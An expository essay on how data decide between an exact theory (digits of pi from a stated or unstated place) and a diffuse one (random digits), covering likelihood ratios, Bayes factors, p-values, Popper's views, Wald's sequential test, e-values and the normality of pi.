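# Digits of pi or random digits? How data decide between exact and diffuse theories

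## Two theories about a row of digits

Statisticians and philosophers of science study how observations should bear on the choice between rival theories. The choice is easy when one theory rules out what happened. It is harder when every theory allows the observation and they differ only in how probable they make it, and harder still when a theory is so flexible that some version of it fits almost anything. A row of digits makes a good test case because the probabilities are exact and anyone can check them. One theory is that the digits come from the decimal expansion of pi; another is that a process like rolling a fair ten-sided die produced them. The two main schools of statistics, Bayesian and frequentist, evaluate such theories differently.

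The basic puzzle is older than either school. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), imagined finding loose letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". Nobody would attribute this to chance, even though a blind shuffle gives the same probability to each of the roughly 3.6 billion distinguishable orders of the fourteen letters. Laplace explained that, because the word is in use, it is incomparably more probable that a person arranged the letters this way than that a shuffle did. He added that if no language had the word, we would not suspect that anyone had arranged them.

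Jean d'Alembert had used a longer version of the example in 1767, in *Doubts and Questions on the Calculus of Probabilities*. He compared three rows: the Latin word Constantinopolitanensibus, the same twenty-five letters in alphabetical order, and the same letters jumbled. A sane man, he wrote, would bet everything that the Latin word did not come about by chance, and would be almost as ready to bet the same on the alphabetical row. D'Alembert concluded that the three rows are equally possible in mathematics but not in nature, and that the calculus of probabilities may need some restriction before anyone applies it to physical things. Laplace's account, which statistics has followed, needs no such restriction. A shuffle is exactly as likely to produce the orderly rows as the jumbled one, and the orderly rows stand out because a rival explanation, that someone who knew the word or the alphabet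 arranged the letters, makes them far more probable than a shuffle does.

### Why a small probability refutes nothing by itself

Two theories might account for the row 141592. On the *random-digits theory*, the digits are independent, and each is equally likely to be any of the ten digits from 0 to 9. On the *named-place theory*, the row consists of the digits of pi starting from one stated place, here the first place after the decimal point. Pi begins 3.14159265, so the named-place theory gives 141592 probability 1 and every other row probability 0. The random-digits theory gives 141592 probability (1/10)^6, or one in a million.

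The random-digits theory gives every row of six digits the same probability, one in a million. Laplace used one such row, 475813, as his example of an ordinary event. Nobody is surprised when someone draws it from an urn of a million numbers, because nobody had a reason to expect it more or less than any other. If a probability of one in a million were enough to refute a theory, any row would refute the random-digits theory, even if the theory were true.

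Longer rows only make the probabilities smaller. Romashchenko and Shen (2021), in *Randomness tests*, recall the scene in Tom Stoppard's play in which Rosencrantz and Guildenstern see a coin land heads 85 times in a row. With a fair coin, this has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>85</sup>, and most people would conclude that the coin wasn't fair. But every other sequence of 85 tosses has the same probability, so Rosencrantz could cite that probability against a fair coin whatever came up. Looking at the row doesn't settle the matter either. Khrennikov (2015), in *Randomness*, prints 258 binary digits that match most people's idea of a random sequence, then reveals that they are the first binary digits of pi.

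The row 141593 would be a *strict refutation* of the named-place theory, since that row is impossible if the theory is true. No row can strictly refute the random-digits theory, which allows them all. That theory is open only to *practical refutation*, in which the data are possible under the theory but so much less probable than under a rival that people give the theory up. Practical refutation therefore requires a rival and some way of comparing how well the two theories predict the data.

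### Likelihood ratios and odds

The usual score for comparing two theories is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the data under one theory divided by their probability under the other. For 141592, the likelihood ratio of the named-place theory to the random-digits theory is 1 divided by 1/1,000,000, or a million.

For Bayesians, who take their name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, that is half of the calculation. The other half is the *prior odds*, how the two theories compare in credibility before the data arrive. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*, how they compare afterwards:

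posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 for the named-place theory over the random-digits theory. The row of digits multiplies these odds by a million, so the posterior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the named-place theory. Someone who started at 1 to a billion would end at 1 to 1,000 and would still, consistently, believe the digits were random. Laplace's rule for reasoning from events to causes is the same, since it weights each cause by its prior probability times the probability that it would produce the event.

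Setting very long prior odds against a theory is not necessarily stubborn. Yudkowsky (2007), in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations and a box that always beeps for the winning one but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. If ten independent boxes all beep for a combination, the likelihood ratio is 4<sup>10</sup>, slightly over a million, which is about what the six digits supply. But more than a hundred losing combinations would also set off all ten boxes, so a buyer who chose the first combination to do so would almost certainly hold a losing ticket.

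Without prior odds, likelihood ratios can favor implausible hypotheses. If you turn over the top card of a shuffled deck and find the ace of diamonds, the likelihood ratio favors a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal deck by a factor of 52, because the trick deck gave this result probability 1 and the normal deck gave it 1/52. The same happens with any other card and its matching trick deck. The statistician Richard Royall, whose example this is, accepted that the card is evidence for the trick deck, but said that our prior beliefs about decks are strong enough to outweigh it.

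As with a trick deck, anyone who sees 475813 can propose afterward that somebody planned to write it, and the data favor this theory over chance by a factor of a million. This is harmless because there are a million such theories, one for each possible row, and they must share the prior odds. Suppose that together they start at odds of 1 to 1,000 against chance, shared equally, so that each starts at 1 to a billion. The data multiply the odds of the theory that fits by a million, which brings them to 1 to 1,000, and eliminate the other 999,999 theories. The odds that somebody planned the row are therefore the same as before. The row 141592 is stronger evidence of planning only because pi is famous, and a person who plans a row of digits is much more likely to choose pi's than 475813.

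The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in the Error Statistics post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), thinks this fixes the wrong thing. She argues that a hypothesis built to fit the data deserves less credit than the same hypothesis stated in advance, even though its prior probability is the same in both cases. She faults the procedure, which would have found a well-fitting rival whatever the data. With six digits, the sum above seems an adequate reply, since anyone can count the rivals that would have fit as well. Her complaint has force in most real disputes, where nobody has such a list and whoever favours a pattern also sets its prior odds.

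### Two ways of being diffuse

A *sharp* theory puts all or most of its probability on a few possible results, as the named-place theory does. The opposite is a *diffuse* theory, of which there are two quite different kinds.

The random-digits theory is diffuse over results because it spreads its probability evenly over a million rows. It is still a single, completely specified theory, since it gives every row a definite probability.

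Under the *some-place theory*, the row consists of digits of pi starting at some place. A *version* is one fully specified member of a family of theories, here one starting place. The some-place theory is diffuse over versions because it leaves the starting place open, but each version is completely exact. If the row starts at the fourth decimal place, for example, it must be 592653.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave this distinction its standard form. They called a hypothesis *simple* if it fixes the probability of every possible result, and *composite* if it leaves some quantity open. For example, the hypothesis that measurements follow a bell curve with a stated average and any width is composite. In their terms, the random-digits theory is simple even though it allows every row. The some-place theory is composite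 because it leaves the place open, even though each of its versions allows only one row.

| Theory | Versions | Six-digit rows that each version allows | Probability of 141592 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-place (first decimal place) | One | One | 1 |
| Some-place | One for each place in pi, without end | One | 1 on versions that start where these digits occur, 0 on the others |
| Random-digits | One | All 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

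A theory can also be diffuse in both ways at once. An example is the theory that the digits are independent, with unequal and unspecified probabilities.

The some-place row of the table has no single number in its last column, so it gives no likelihood ratio. Bayesians supply the number by averaging over the possible starting places. Suppose the row of digits starts at one of pi's first ten decimal places, each equally credible beforehand. The ten versions of this theory predict 141592, 415926, 159265 and so on up to 589793. Only the first version fits, so the family's probability for 141592 is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0, or 1/10. Dividing by the random-digits theory's probability of one in a million gives 100,000. This is a *Bayes factor*, a likelihood ratio in which a theory's probability for the data is an average over its versions, each weighted by its prior probability. Naming the right place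 would have made the ratio ten times as large. If the list of places is endless, they can't all have equal weight, so the sum needs more care.

### p-values and the two kinds of error

Frequentists reject the prior odds. According to Sober, in *The probabilistic turn*, their first rule is never to speak of the probability of a hypothesis. They want an objective justification for every probability, such as frequency data or a well-tested theory, and the odds of 1 to 10,000 for a row of digits have neither. Instead, they ask how often a method of testing would lead people to a wrong conclusion.

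Their best-known tool is the *p-value*, the probability, if the tested theory is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Because it covers a whole class of results, it isn't small merely because every individual row is improbable. But the tester has to decide what counts as extreme. Suppose a tester of the random-digits theory uses the sum of the digits. For 141592 the sum is 22, and the average for random rows is 27. About 53% of random rows have a sum at least that far from 27, so the p-value is 0.53 and the row looks ordinary. If the tester instead counts how many digits, from the left, agree with pi's decimals, all six agree. Only one random row in a million does as well, so the p-value is 0.000001.

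The tester rejects the theory if the p-value is at or below a chosen threshold, called the *significance level*. The usual level is 0.05. Romashchenko and Shen mention a proposal, signed by 72 people, to lower it to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, and remark that both figures are clearly arbitrary. They think the threshold should depend on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

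They also discuss fixing the test before seeing the data, as a safeguard against choosing a flattering measure. The rule is good but has uncomfortable exceptions. Someone who buys a book of random digits and finds that it contains the decimal expansion of 8.5 times pi would seem to have grounds for complaint, though hardly anyone would have thought of that test beforehand. One response, described by Vitányi in *Randomness*, is to judge a pattern by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it.

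A test can go wrong by rejecting a true theory or by keeping a false one. Neyman and Pearson compared these errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, and left it to the investigator to decide which is worse in a given case. Suppose Anna rejects the random-digits theory only if the row is 141592, and Ben rejects it only if the row is 475813. If the theory is true, each of them wrongly rejects it once in a million rows, so the rules are equally good on that count. If the named-place theory is true, Anna never makes a mistake and Ben always does. We therefore have a reason to prefer Anna's rule only when we also consider the named-place theory.

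Neyman and Pearson used this point to settle an old disagreement. Joseph Bertrand had held that no test based on a small probability could give reliable results, while Émile Borel thought such tests could work if the feature they used was in some way remarkable. They agreed with Bertrand that no probability test can by itself provide valuable evidence that a single hypothesis is true or false. But Borel was right in the sense that following a rule over many cases can make it rare both to reject a true theory and to keep a false one. Neyman and Pearson then showed which rule is best when both theories are fully specified. Among rules that reject a true theory equally often, the one that least often keeps a false theory rejects a theory whenever the likelihood ratio in its rival's favour reaches a fixed value. Frequentists and Bayesians both rely on this ratio, but disagree about whether to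 multiply it by prior odds.

They disagree more sharply about theories with many versions. Bayesians average the probability of the data over the versions, while Neyman and Pearson's likelihood criterion uses only the version of a composite hypothesis that fits the data best. For the family of ten starting places, the criterion gives 141592 a probability of 1, and the Bayesian average gives it 1/10. Adding more starting places leaves the best fit at 1, but if all the places are equally credible, the average falls almost in inverse proportion to their number.

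## Pi from a stated place against random digits

When a theory states where in pi the digits start, there are no starting places to average over, so the Bayes factor is again a plain likelihood ratio. Suppose a machine prints digits one at a time, and the stated place is again pi's first decimal. The stated-place theory gives each correct digit probability 1 and the random-digits theory gives it 1/10, so every match multiplies the odds in favor of the stated-place theory by 10. A wrong digit has probability 0 under the stated-place theory, so it reduces those odds to zero, and later matches cannot raise them.

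The table is for someone who starts at odds of a million to one against the named-place theory. The last column assumes that there is no third theory.

| Matches so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds, named-place to random-digits | Probability of the named-place theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
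| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |

Someone who starts with odds of one to a billion for pi needs only three more matching digits to reach the same odds as someone who starts at one to a million. A few more digits can therefore overcome differences in prior odds that look irreconcilable, because each matching digit multiplies the odds for pi by ten.

The ratio compares only the two theories in it, though. The fraction 355/113, an old approximation to pi, has decimals that begin 14159292, which agree with pi's for six places and then have a 9 where pi has a 6. After six matches, the theory that the machine is dividing 355 by 113 and the named-place theory have gained equally on the random-digits theory, so the odds between them haven't changed. The seventh digit refutes at least one of them.

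If the digits are random, the theory that they come from a stated place in pi correctly predicts the first k of them with probability 10<sup>-k</sup>. The first digit refutes it nine times in ten, and refuting it takes 1.11 digits on average (1 divided by 0.9), including the mismatched digit.

### Testing in both directions

A frequentist can take either theory as the null hypothesis. Suppose she decides beforehand to read k digits and to reject the random-digits theory if all of them match pi. She wrongly rejects it with probability 10<sup>-k</sup> if the digits are random, and always rejects it if the named-place theory is true. If she instead tests the named-place theory and rejects it at any mismatch, she never rejects it when it is true, and wrongly keeps it with probability 10<sup>-k</sup> when the digits are random. Both tests follow the same rule, with the type I and type II errors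 swapped. Rejecting the random-digits theory takes at least two digits at the usual significance level of 0.05, and three at the stricter 0.005.

With a fixed amount of data, reducing the chance of rejecting a true theory usually increases the chance of failing to reject a false one. Here the chance of wrongly rejecting pi is zero however many digits are checked, and the chance of mistaking random digits for pi falls tenfold with each digit.

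The p-value still needs care, because it can conflict with the likelihood ratio. Suppose the machine prints 1417, which matches pi for three digits and then misses. If the tester counts the matches before the first miss, the p-value for the random-digits theory is 0.001, since one random row in a thousand does at least as well. She would reject the random-digits theory at either level. But the same row strictly refutes the named-place theory, so the likelihood ratio is zero, and under Neyman and Pearson's rule she keeps the random-digits theory. If she wants to reject both, she needs a third theory, and the obvious one is that somebody miscopied pi.

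### Popper on probability statements

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) held that a theory is empirical only if observations could refute it. He saw theories like random digits as a threat to this account of science, because no finite set of observations can contradict a statement of probability. His example is the hypothesis that a coin shows 1 and 0 equally often, tested on a coin that shows 1 every time. Everyone would drop the hypothesis, but a long run of 1s is only improbable under it, and the hypothesis even implies that such runs will occur somewhere in a long enough series of tosses. Observing more such runs doesn't refute it either, because someone can always describe them as parts of one longer and rarer run.

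Yet physicists do give up probability hypotheses, and physics depends on their doing so. According to Popper, they follow a rule of method. They decide to treat extremely improbable events as if the theory ruled them out, and when such events happen they regard the theory as "practically falsified".

Popper's rule is that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. Without this rule, he wrote, somebody could claim that particles move entirely at random and that the law of gravity is an accident. The chance that random motions would imitate gravity throughout some cosmic period is tiny, but it isn't zero, so a world that lasts long enough will almost certainly contain such a period. The same argument would explain any other regularity just as well, so Popper called it metaphysics. It would also protect the random-digits theory from the output of any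 machine. If a machine printed a thousand decimals of pi, a believer in random digits could say that such a row was sure to turn up sooner or later.

Popper himself raised the objection that improbable things do happen. Even an event with a probability of one in a trillion can occur, so people who follow the rule will some day reject a true theory. He didn't deny that such events might occur, but replied that nobody could reproduce one at will. If a physicist once saw the gas in a vessel withdraw into one corner, she couldn't make it happen again, and she could never tell whether she had seen a rare event or made a mistake. Deviations that physicists can reproduce at will do count against the theory.

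This seems right for a machine that is still running, because anyone who suspects pi can predict the next twelve digits and check them. It helps less with a row that appears only once, such as twelve digits on a scrap of paper whose author is dead. Nothing can be reproduced there, so the case against chance has to rest on the likelihood ratio and the prior odds. Popper's remark about longer runs also applies to replications, since a determined believer in chance can count all of them as one large accident. The rule is, as Popper presented it, a decision to disregard that objection.

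Popper thought that a physicist would decline to name the probability below which a result is too improbable. When a result depends on huge numbers of molecules, as gas pressure does, the range of results that the theory allows hardly changes if this cut-off moves by several powers of ten. Digits of pi are similar, since moving the cut-off from one in a thousand to one in a million means reading only three more digits.

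### Copying errors

Strict refutation requires a row copied without mistakes. Suppose the copyist gets each digit wrong with probability 1%, and a wrong digit is equally likely to be any of the nine others. The named-place theory then gives a match probability 0.99 and each particular wrong digit probability 1/900. The random-digits theory still gives every digit probability 1/10. A match therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the named-place theory by 9.9, and a mismatch divides them by 90. No digit can reduce these odds to zero, so both theories are open only to practical refutation.

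Take the row 14159765358979320846. It has twenty digits and differs from pi at two of them, the sixth and the seventeenth. The likelihood ratio is

9.9<sup>18</sup> ÷ 90<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.03 × 10<sup>14</sup>

so someone who started at one to a million ends at about a hundred million to one in favour of pi. Without the allowance for errors, the sixth digit would have ended the matter the other way. The evidence can absorb more damage than this. With six mismatches in twenty the ratio is still about 160 in favour of pi, and with seven it drops to about 1 to 5. A random row hardly ever comes near that line, since it agrees with pi at fourteen or more of twenty places only about twice in ten billion rows.

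A frequentist test of the named-place theory on its own rejects it at the 0.05 level. If the error rate is 1%, the probability of two or more errors in twenty digits is 0.017. Yet the same twenty digits are a hundred trillion times more probable under this theory than under the theory that they are random.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued on his blog that a result like the 0.017 is useful even without a rival model. He thinks that every model he has ever worked with is false, so he tests a model to find out how it is false, and he is content to find a flaw before anyone has something better. In this case the flaw is in the error rate. A copyist who gets 10% of digits wrong gives a ratio of 9<sup>16</sup>, or 1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup>, and fits the row 18 times better than the careful copyist does. The test alone detected a problem but couldn't show whether to give up pi or the 1% error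 rate. To decide that, the tester had to compare specific alternatives.

A practical refutation is reliable only if the allowance for errors also covers the kinds of mistakes that occur. Suppose the copyist skips the sixth digit of pi and copies the rest correctly, giving 14159653589793238462. The fifteen digits after the fifth are then all one place out, and none of them matches. With the same 1% allowance, the likelihood ratio is about 5 × 10<sup>-25</sup>, which is overwhelming evidence against pi, although a person with a table of pi would quickly spot the mistake. If the theory also gives each digit a 1% chance of being skipped, the ratio rises above 10<sup>17</sup>.

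### Watching the digits as they arrive

So far the tester has read a fixed number of digits. In practice people look as they go and stop when they have seen enough, which makes false alarms more likely with p-values. Suppose someone tests random digits for too many or too few odd ones at the 0.05 level, and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with a single check, about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks as the digits accumulate, and about 37% with a hundred. If they keep checking indefinitely, they are certain to get a false alarm eventually.

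Abraham Wald published a remedy in 1945. His sequential test updates the likelihood ratio of the rival to the tested theory after each observation and compares it with two limits. The tester accepts the rival if the ratio reaches the upper limit, accepts the tested theory if it falls to the lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. If the acceptable probability is a for wrongly rejecting the tested theory and b for wrongly keeping it, the limits are about (1 − b)/a and b/(1 − a). When a is one in a million and b is one in a thousand, the limits are roughly a million and a thousandth.

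With 1% copying errors, the test usually ends after seven digits if the named-place theory is true, since six matches give a ratio of 941,480 and a seventh raises it past nine million. If the digits are random, two mismatches at the start lower the ratio to 1/8,100, and the test ends after 2.4 digits on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two theories is true.

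### The likelihood ratio as winnings

A bet shows why the ratio can be checked constantly. Suppose a bookmaker believes the digits are random and pays ten times the stake on a correct guess, which is fair if he is right. A gambler who believes in the named-place theory starts with $1 and bets everything on pi's next digit each time. Her money in dollars always equals the likelihood ratio, so she has $10 after one match, $100 after two, and nothing after the first mismatch.

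If she allows for 1% copying errors, she puts 99 cents on pi's digit and a ninth of a cent on each of the others. A match leaves her with $9.90 and a mismatch with 1/90 of a dollar, the same factors as before. If the digits are random, her average after one round is 0.1 × 9.9 + 0.9 × 1/90, which is exactly $1. She doesn't need to know the error rate precisely either. A gambler who bets half her money on pi's digit each round and keeps the rest turns $1 into about $5.3 trillion on the twenty-digit row with two swapped digits.

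In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if the bookmaker's theory is true, the probability that such a gambler's money ever reaches 1/a dollars is at most a, however long she plays. Suppose she quits as soon as she has $20. The game is fair, so her average final wealth can't exceed the $1 she started with. If she reaches $20 with probability p, that average is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on recordings from nerve cells, points out that an analyst who waits for a ratio of 20 before rejecting a theory will therefore reject a true one at most 5% of the time, even if she peeks at the data, stops early or collects more as she likes.

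The bound is often too cautious. de la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, worked out by exactly how much. Multiply the threshold by the true probability of reaching it. The shortfall from 1 has three possible sources:

- The gambler may overshoot the threshold.
- Her bets may be worse than fair.
- She may still hold money in runs that never reach the threshold.

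If a gambler bets everything on pi, her wealth jumps from $10 to $100, so the chance that she ever passes $20 on random digits is 1%, below the 5% bound. The threshold accounts for 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 of her expected wealth of $1, and the average overshoot accounts for the other 80 × 0.01 = 0.8. If she aims for $100, there is no overshoot and she has nothing left when she loses, so the bound is exact. With the 1% allowance for copying errors and a threshold of a million, the true chance of a false alarm is about one in six million, compared with a bound of one in a million. De la Peña and colleagues use this slack to lower the threshold while keeping the promised error rate, so that a false theory is rejected sooner.

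### E-values

Statisticians have recently begun to call such winnings *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the tested theory is true, like the final wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 at fair or unfavourable odds. The likelihood ratio between two fully specified theories is an e-value against the one in the denominator. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) compares e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 properties that different schools have wanted from a measure of evidence. E-values lack some of these properties, but they keep the long-run error rates that frequentists want, and researchers can multiply them across independent studies. With p-values, deciding to run a second study because the first looked promising upsets the calculation.

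The guarantee depends on placing each bet before seeing the result. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) recommends betting partly because it lets a researcher change her mind halfway and pursue a different pattern, as long as each new bet risks only what she has left from the earlier ones. A gambler who does badly on pi may bet what remains on the digits of the number e, but she may not bet on digits that have already come up.

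*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulates tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time and tests that bias against a fair coin. With the 65% fixed in advance, the likelihood ratio reached 20 within 200 tosses in 97% of 500 runs, half of them by about toss 50. When the ratio instead used whichever bias best fitted the tosses so far, it drifted upwards and the guarantee against false alarms no longer held. The pi theory makes much sharper predictions than the biased coin. Its ratio against random digits passes 20 at the second digit, and each matching digit adds about fifty times as much to the logarithm of the ratio as an average toss of the biased coin.

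A small e-value need not favour the tested theory. Somebody who bets everything on pi from the first decimal place and sees 415926 loses all her money at once, but the digits are hardly random, since they are pi from the second place. Nor does a large e-value necessarily favour the theory behind the bets. Chugg and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Ryabko and Monarev that ordinary file compression, such as zip, can noticeably shorten the output of some standard random number generators. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value, so it is evidence against randomness, but not evidence that zip produced the numbers.

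### A sequence that may fail only one test

As far as anyone knows, zip cannot compress pi's binary digits. In *Quantum Randomness and Value Indefiniteness*, Calude and Svozil (2008) compared a sequence of quantum coin tosses with the binary digits of pi from a very remote place, the "571113th billion prime number place". They speculated that these digits of pi might pass every statistical and algorithmic test of randomness except a test of whether they are the digits of pi from that place.

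Pi's digits are conjectured to look random to the usual tests. A test is a betting strategy settled in advance, and the usual strategies look for digits that are too common, pairs that repeat or rows that compress. These patterns give a gambler no reason to bet on the correct next digit, but she can predict it if she has the theory that the digits start at a stated place in pi. Each matching binary digit doubles the odds in favor of that theory over random digits, so forty matches multiply the odds by about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>, about as much as twelve matching decimal digits would. Anyone who hadn't thought of that place would see ordinary noise. How much prior credibility such an odd theory deserves is a question about simplicity, which is better discussed in the case of patterns noticed after the fact.

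Calude and Svozil also argued, from results in quantum mechanics, that no computer program can generate all of an infinite sequence of quantum tosses, so such a sequence can't be the digits of pi. But randomness in their sense is a property of infinite sequences, and changing any finite part doesn't affect it. Their argument therefore distinguishes the two sources in principle, but it can't be used to identify the source of any row that people will actually see.

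### Places too remote to compute

To bet on pi from a remote place, the gambler has to know what the digits there are. For binary digits this is easier than it sounds. Bailey and Crandall (2001), in *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions*, explain a method that works on the formula

π = Σ (1/16<sup>n</sup>) × [4/(8n+1) − 2/(8n+4) − 1/(8n+5) − 1/(8n+6)]

where n runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplying pi by 16<sup>d</sup> moves its base-16 digits d places to the left, and only the part after the point matters. The computer can therefore throw away whole numbers at every step, and it never has to store the earlier digits. By 2001 people had used the method to reach the quadrillionth binary digit. Others have since computed the 100 quadrillionth digit in base 16, which is roughly the 400 quadrillionth in binary. If Calude and Svozil's phrase means the 571,113-billionth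 prime, their place is near 20 quadrillion, so somebody with enough computing time could run the one test that their sequence fails.

People who set records for pi already test digits at a stated place. Under the rules in Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a team can check its result by computing a few base-16 digits at the end with a separate method and comparing them with the last digits of the main computation. If an error would have left random digits there, each matching digit multiplies the odds that the computation is correct by 16. For a record of 300 trillion digits in 2025, the main computation took 225 days and the check took about six hours.

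The current record for computing pi is 314 trillion decimal digits. The technology site StorageReview finished the run in November 2025 after 110 days on one server, according to Alexander Yee's page for *y-cruncher*, the program it used. The formula above works in base 16 and therefore in binary, but it doesn't give decimal digits directly. Suppose someone claims that a row of decimal digits is pi from place 500 trillion. That theory allows exactly one row, and nobody can tell whether it is this one until someone computes the digits. Once someone does, the odds of pi against random digits will rise by a factor of 10 for every match, or fall to zero if any digit differs, though the row itself hasn't changed.

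Nobody will compute the digits at place 10<sup>100</sup>, because the work grows at least in proportion to the place. The named-place theory is still exact, and a single wrong digit would strictly refute it, but nobody can know that a digit is wrong. A person who can't compute the digits has no reason to expect one rather than another, so for her the theory gives each digit a probability of 1/10, just as the random-digits theory does. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the row gets. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) requires that, in a betting game that tests a theory, no strategy reliably makes money if the theory is true and some strategy makes money in the long run if it is false. Here the gambler has nothing useful to bet on even if the random-digits theory is false.

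The gambler can guarantee herself only a tiny profit. Kurt Mahler proved in 1953 that no fraction with a whole-number denominator q greater than 1 comes closer to pi than 1/q<sup>42</sup>. The 41N digits after place N therefore can't all be zeros, since pi would then be too close to a fraction with denominator 10<sup>N</sup>. She makes this profit by dividing her dollar equally among all the other sequences of 41N digits. For N = 10<sup>100</sup>, she must wait for 4.1 × 10<sup>101</sup> digits to win about 10<sup>-41N</sup> dollars.

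## Pi from some unstated place: a theory with infinitely many versions

On the some-place theory, the digits come from pi, starting at an unstated place. A wrong digit no longer refutes the theory. If the machine prints 1417, the digits can't start at pi's first decimal, but 1417 may well appear later in pi, and a believer can say the digits start there. If the next digit doesn't fit that place, she can look for another. She is sure to find one only if every finite string of digits appears somewhere in pi, which nobody has proved.

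### Does pi contain every row of digits?

Mathematicians call a number *normal* in base 10 if every finite row of digits turns up in its decimals as often as it would among random digits. In the long run, each digit then makes up a tenth of the decimals, each pair of digits makes up a hundredth of the adjacent pairs, and so on for longer rows. If pi is normal, every finite row occurs in it infinitely often, so no finite row can strictly refute the some-place theory.

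No data can strictly refute the some-place theory if every row of digits occurs somewhere in pi, however rarely. This condition is weaker than normality, but Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?* points out that it is also unproved. No one has shown that the digit 5 appears in pi after the quadrillionth place.

Mathematicians nevertheless expect pi to be normal. Borel proved in 1909 that a number picked at random from a stretch of the number line is normal with probability 1. The known digits also fit this expectation. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, used the 314 trillion computed decimals as coordinates for about 22 trillion points in a square, and counted the points that fell inside a quarter circle. If the digits scatter the points evenly, the share inside should be about a quarter of pi. The count gave an estimate of 3.1415931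 for pi, which is 1.4 standard errors from the true value, an ordinary result for random digits. As they note, no finite count can prove normality.

*Every Fifth Real Number is Evil* (2025) says that for numbers like pi, e and the square root of 2, "no one has any clue how to prove it." *Irrationality exponent of π* (Cook, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI published a proof of a related result, that pi's *irrationality exponent* is 2. This exponent measures how closely fractions can approach a number, given the size of their denominators. Two is the lowest value an irrational number can have, and almost all numbers have it. The result greatly improves on Mahler's bound of 42, and it implies that, far enough out, a run of zeros starting just after place N can't be much longer than N digits. This limits how early a long run of zeros can occur in pi, but doesn't settle whether one occurs later.

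In 2006 Isaac reduced a simple case of normality for other numbers to a condition on binary expansions. The case was whether 0 and 1 are equally frequent in the binary digits of numbers like the square root of 2. Stephan refuted the condition in autumn 2026 with a computer-checked proof (*Isaac's Condition (TU) is false*), which ruled out this possible route to proving normality. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that pi is normal, or even that it contains every row.

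For some numbers the question is easy to answer because people built them to have the property. *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026) contrasts such numbers with the naturally occurring constants, whose normality it calls a major open problem. The best-known example is Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, which consists of the whole numbers written one after another. It contains 141592 because 141,592 is a whole number. A row that starts with a zero, such as 0141, appears inside 10141. No data can strictly refute the theory that the machine prints digits from some place in Champernowne's number, and this can be proved. The same is probably true of the theory that the digits come from some place in pi, but nobody has proved it.

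### Popper on existence claims

Popper had a general reason to expect this kind of problem. One white raven would refute "All ravens are black," but nobody can refute "There are non-black ravens," because that would require searching the whole world, past and future. He classed pure existence claims like this as metaphysical because no observation could conflict with them.

The some-place theory contains a claim of the same form, that there is a place in pi from which the digits run like this. A single white raven would verify that non-black ravens exist, but finding the row in pi verifies very little, because if pi contains every row, the search was bound to succeed whether the digits came from pi or from a die.

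An existence claim can be refuted if it limits the search. Anyone can check the claim that the row starts somewhere in the first billion places, and if the row isn't there, the claim is strictly refuted. Popper allowed that an existence claim can add to the testable content of a larger theory. A claim about where the row is likely to start adds content in this way, and the Bayesian calculation requires one.

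### Paying for the place

With infinitely many places, a Bayesian can't make them all equally probable. If every place had the same positive probability, however small, the total would be infinite, and if every place had probability zero, the total would be zero. So each place n gets its own weight p(n), and the weights must sum to 1. After k digits, the some-place theory's probability for the data is the total weight of the places that have matched every digit so far. The random-digits theory's probability is 10<sup>-k</sup>. The Bayes factor is therefore

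10<sup>k</sup> × (total weight of the places that still match)

This is also how many dollars a gambler would have if she divided $1 among the places according to their weights and left each stake on its own place.

Suppose the digits do start at place n. That place always matches, so the Bayes factor is at least 10<sup>k</sup> × p(n). This bound reaches 1 when k reaches log<sub>10</sub>(1/p(n)). Until then, the matching digits only make up for not having specified the place. After that, each digit multiplies the odds by about ten, as it would if the place had been named in advance.

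How much the place costs depends on the weights, and three ways of setting them behave very differently:

- Flat weights give each of the first billion places one billionth, and every later place nothing.
- Inverse-square weights give place n the weight 1/(n(n+1)), so the first place gets 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These sum to 1, because 1/(n(n+1)) is 1/n − 1/(n+1) and everything cancels except the first term.
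- Slow weights apply the same fractions to the length of the place number. The one-digit places together get 1/2, the two-digit places 1/6, the three-digit places 1/12, and places of equal length share equally. The weight of place n then falls off roughly like 1/(n (ln n)<sup>2</sup>).

The table gives the number of matching digits that pay for the place.

| The digits start at place | Flat weights | Inverse-square weights | Slow weights |
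|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 6,276 | 9 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 523,551,502 | 9 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| 10<sup>100</sup> | never | 200 | 105 |

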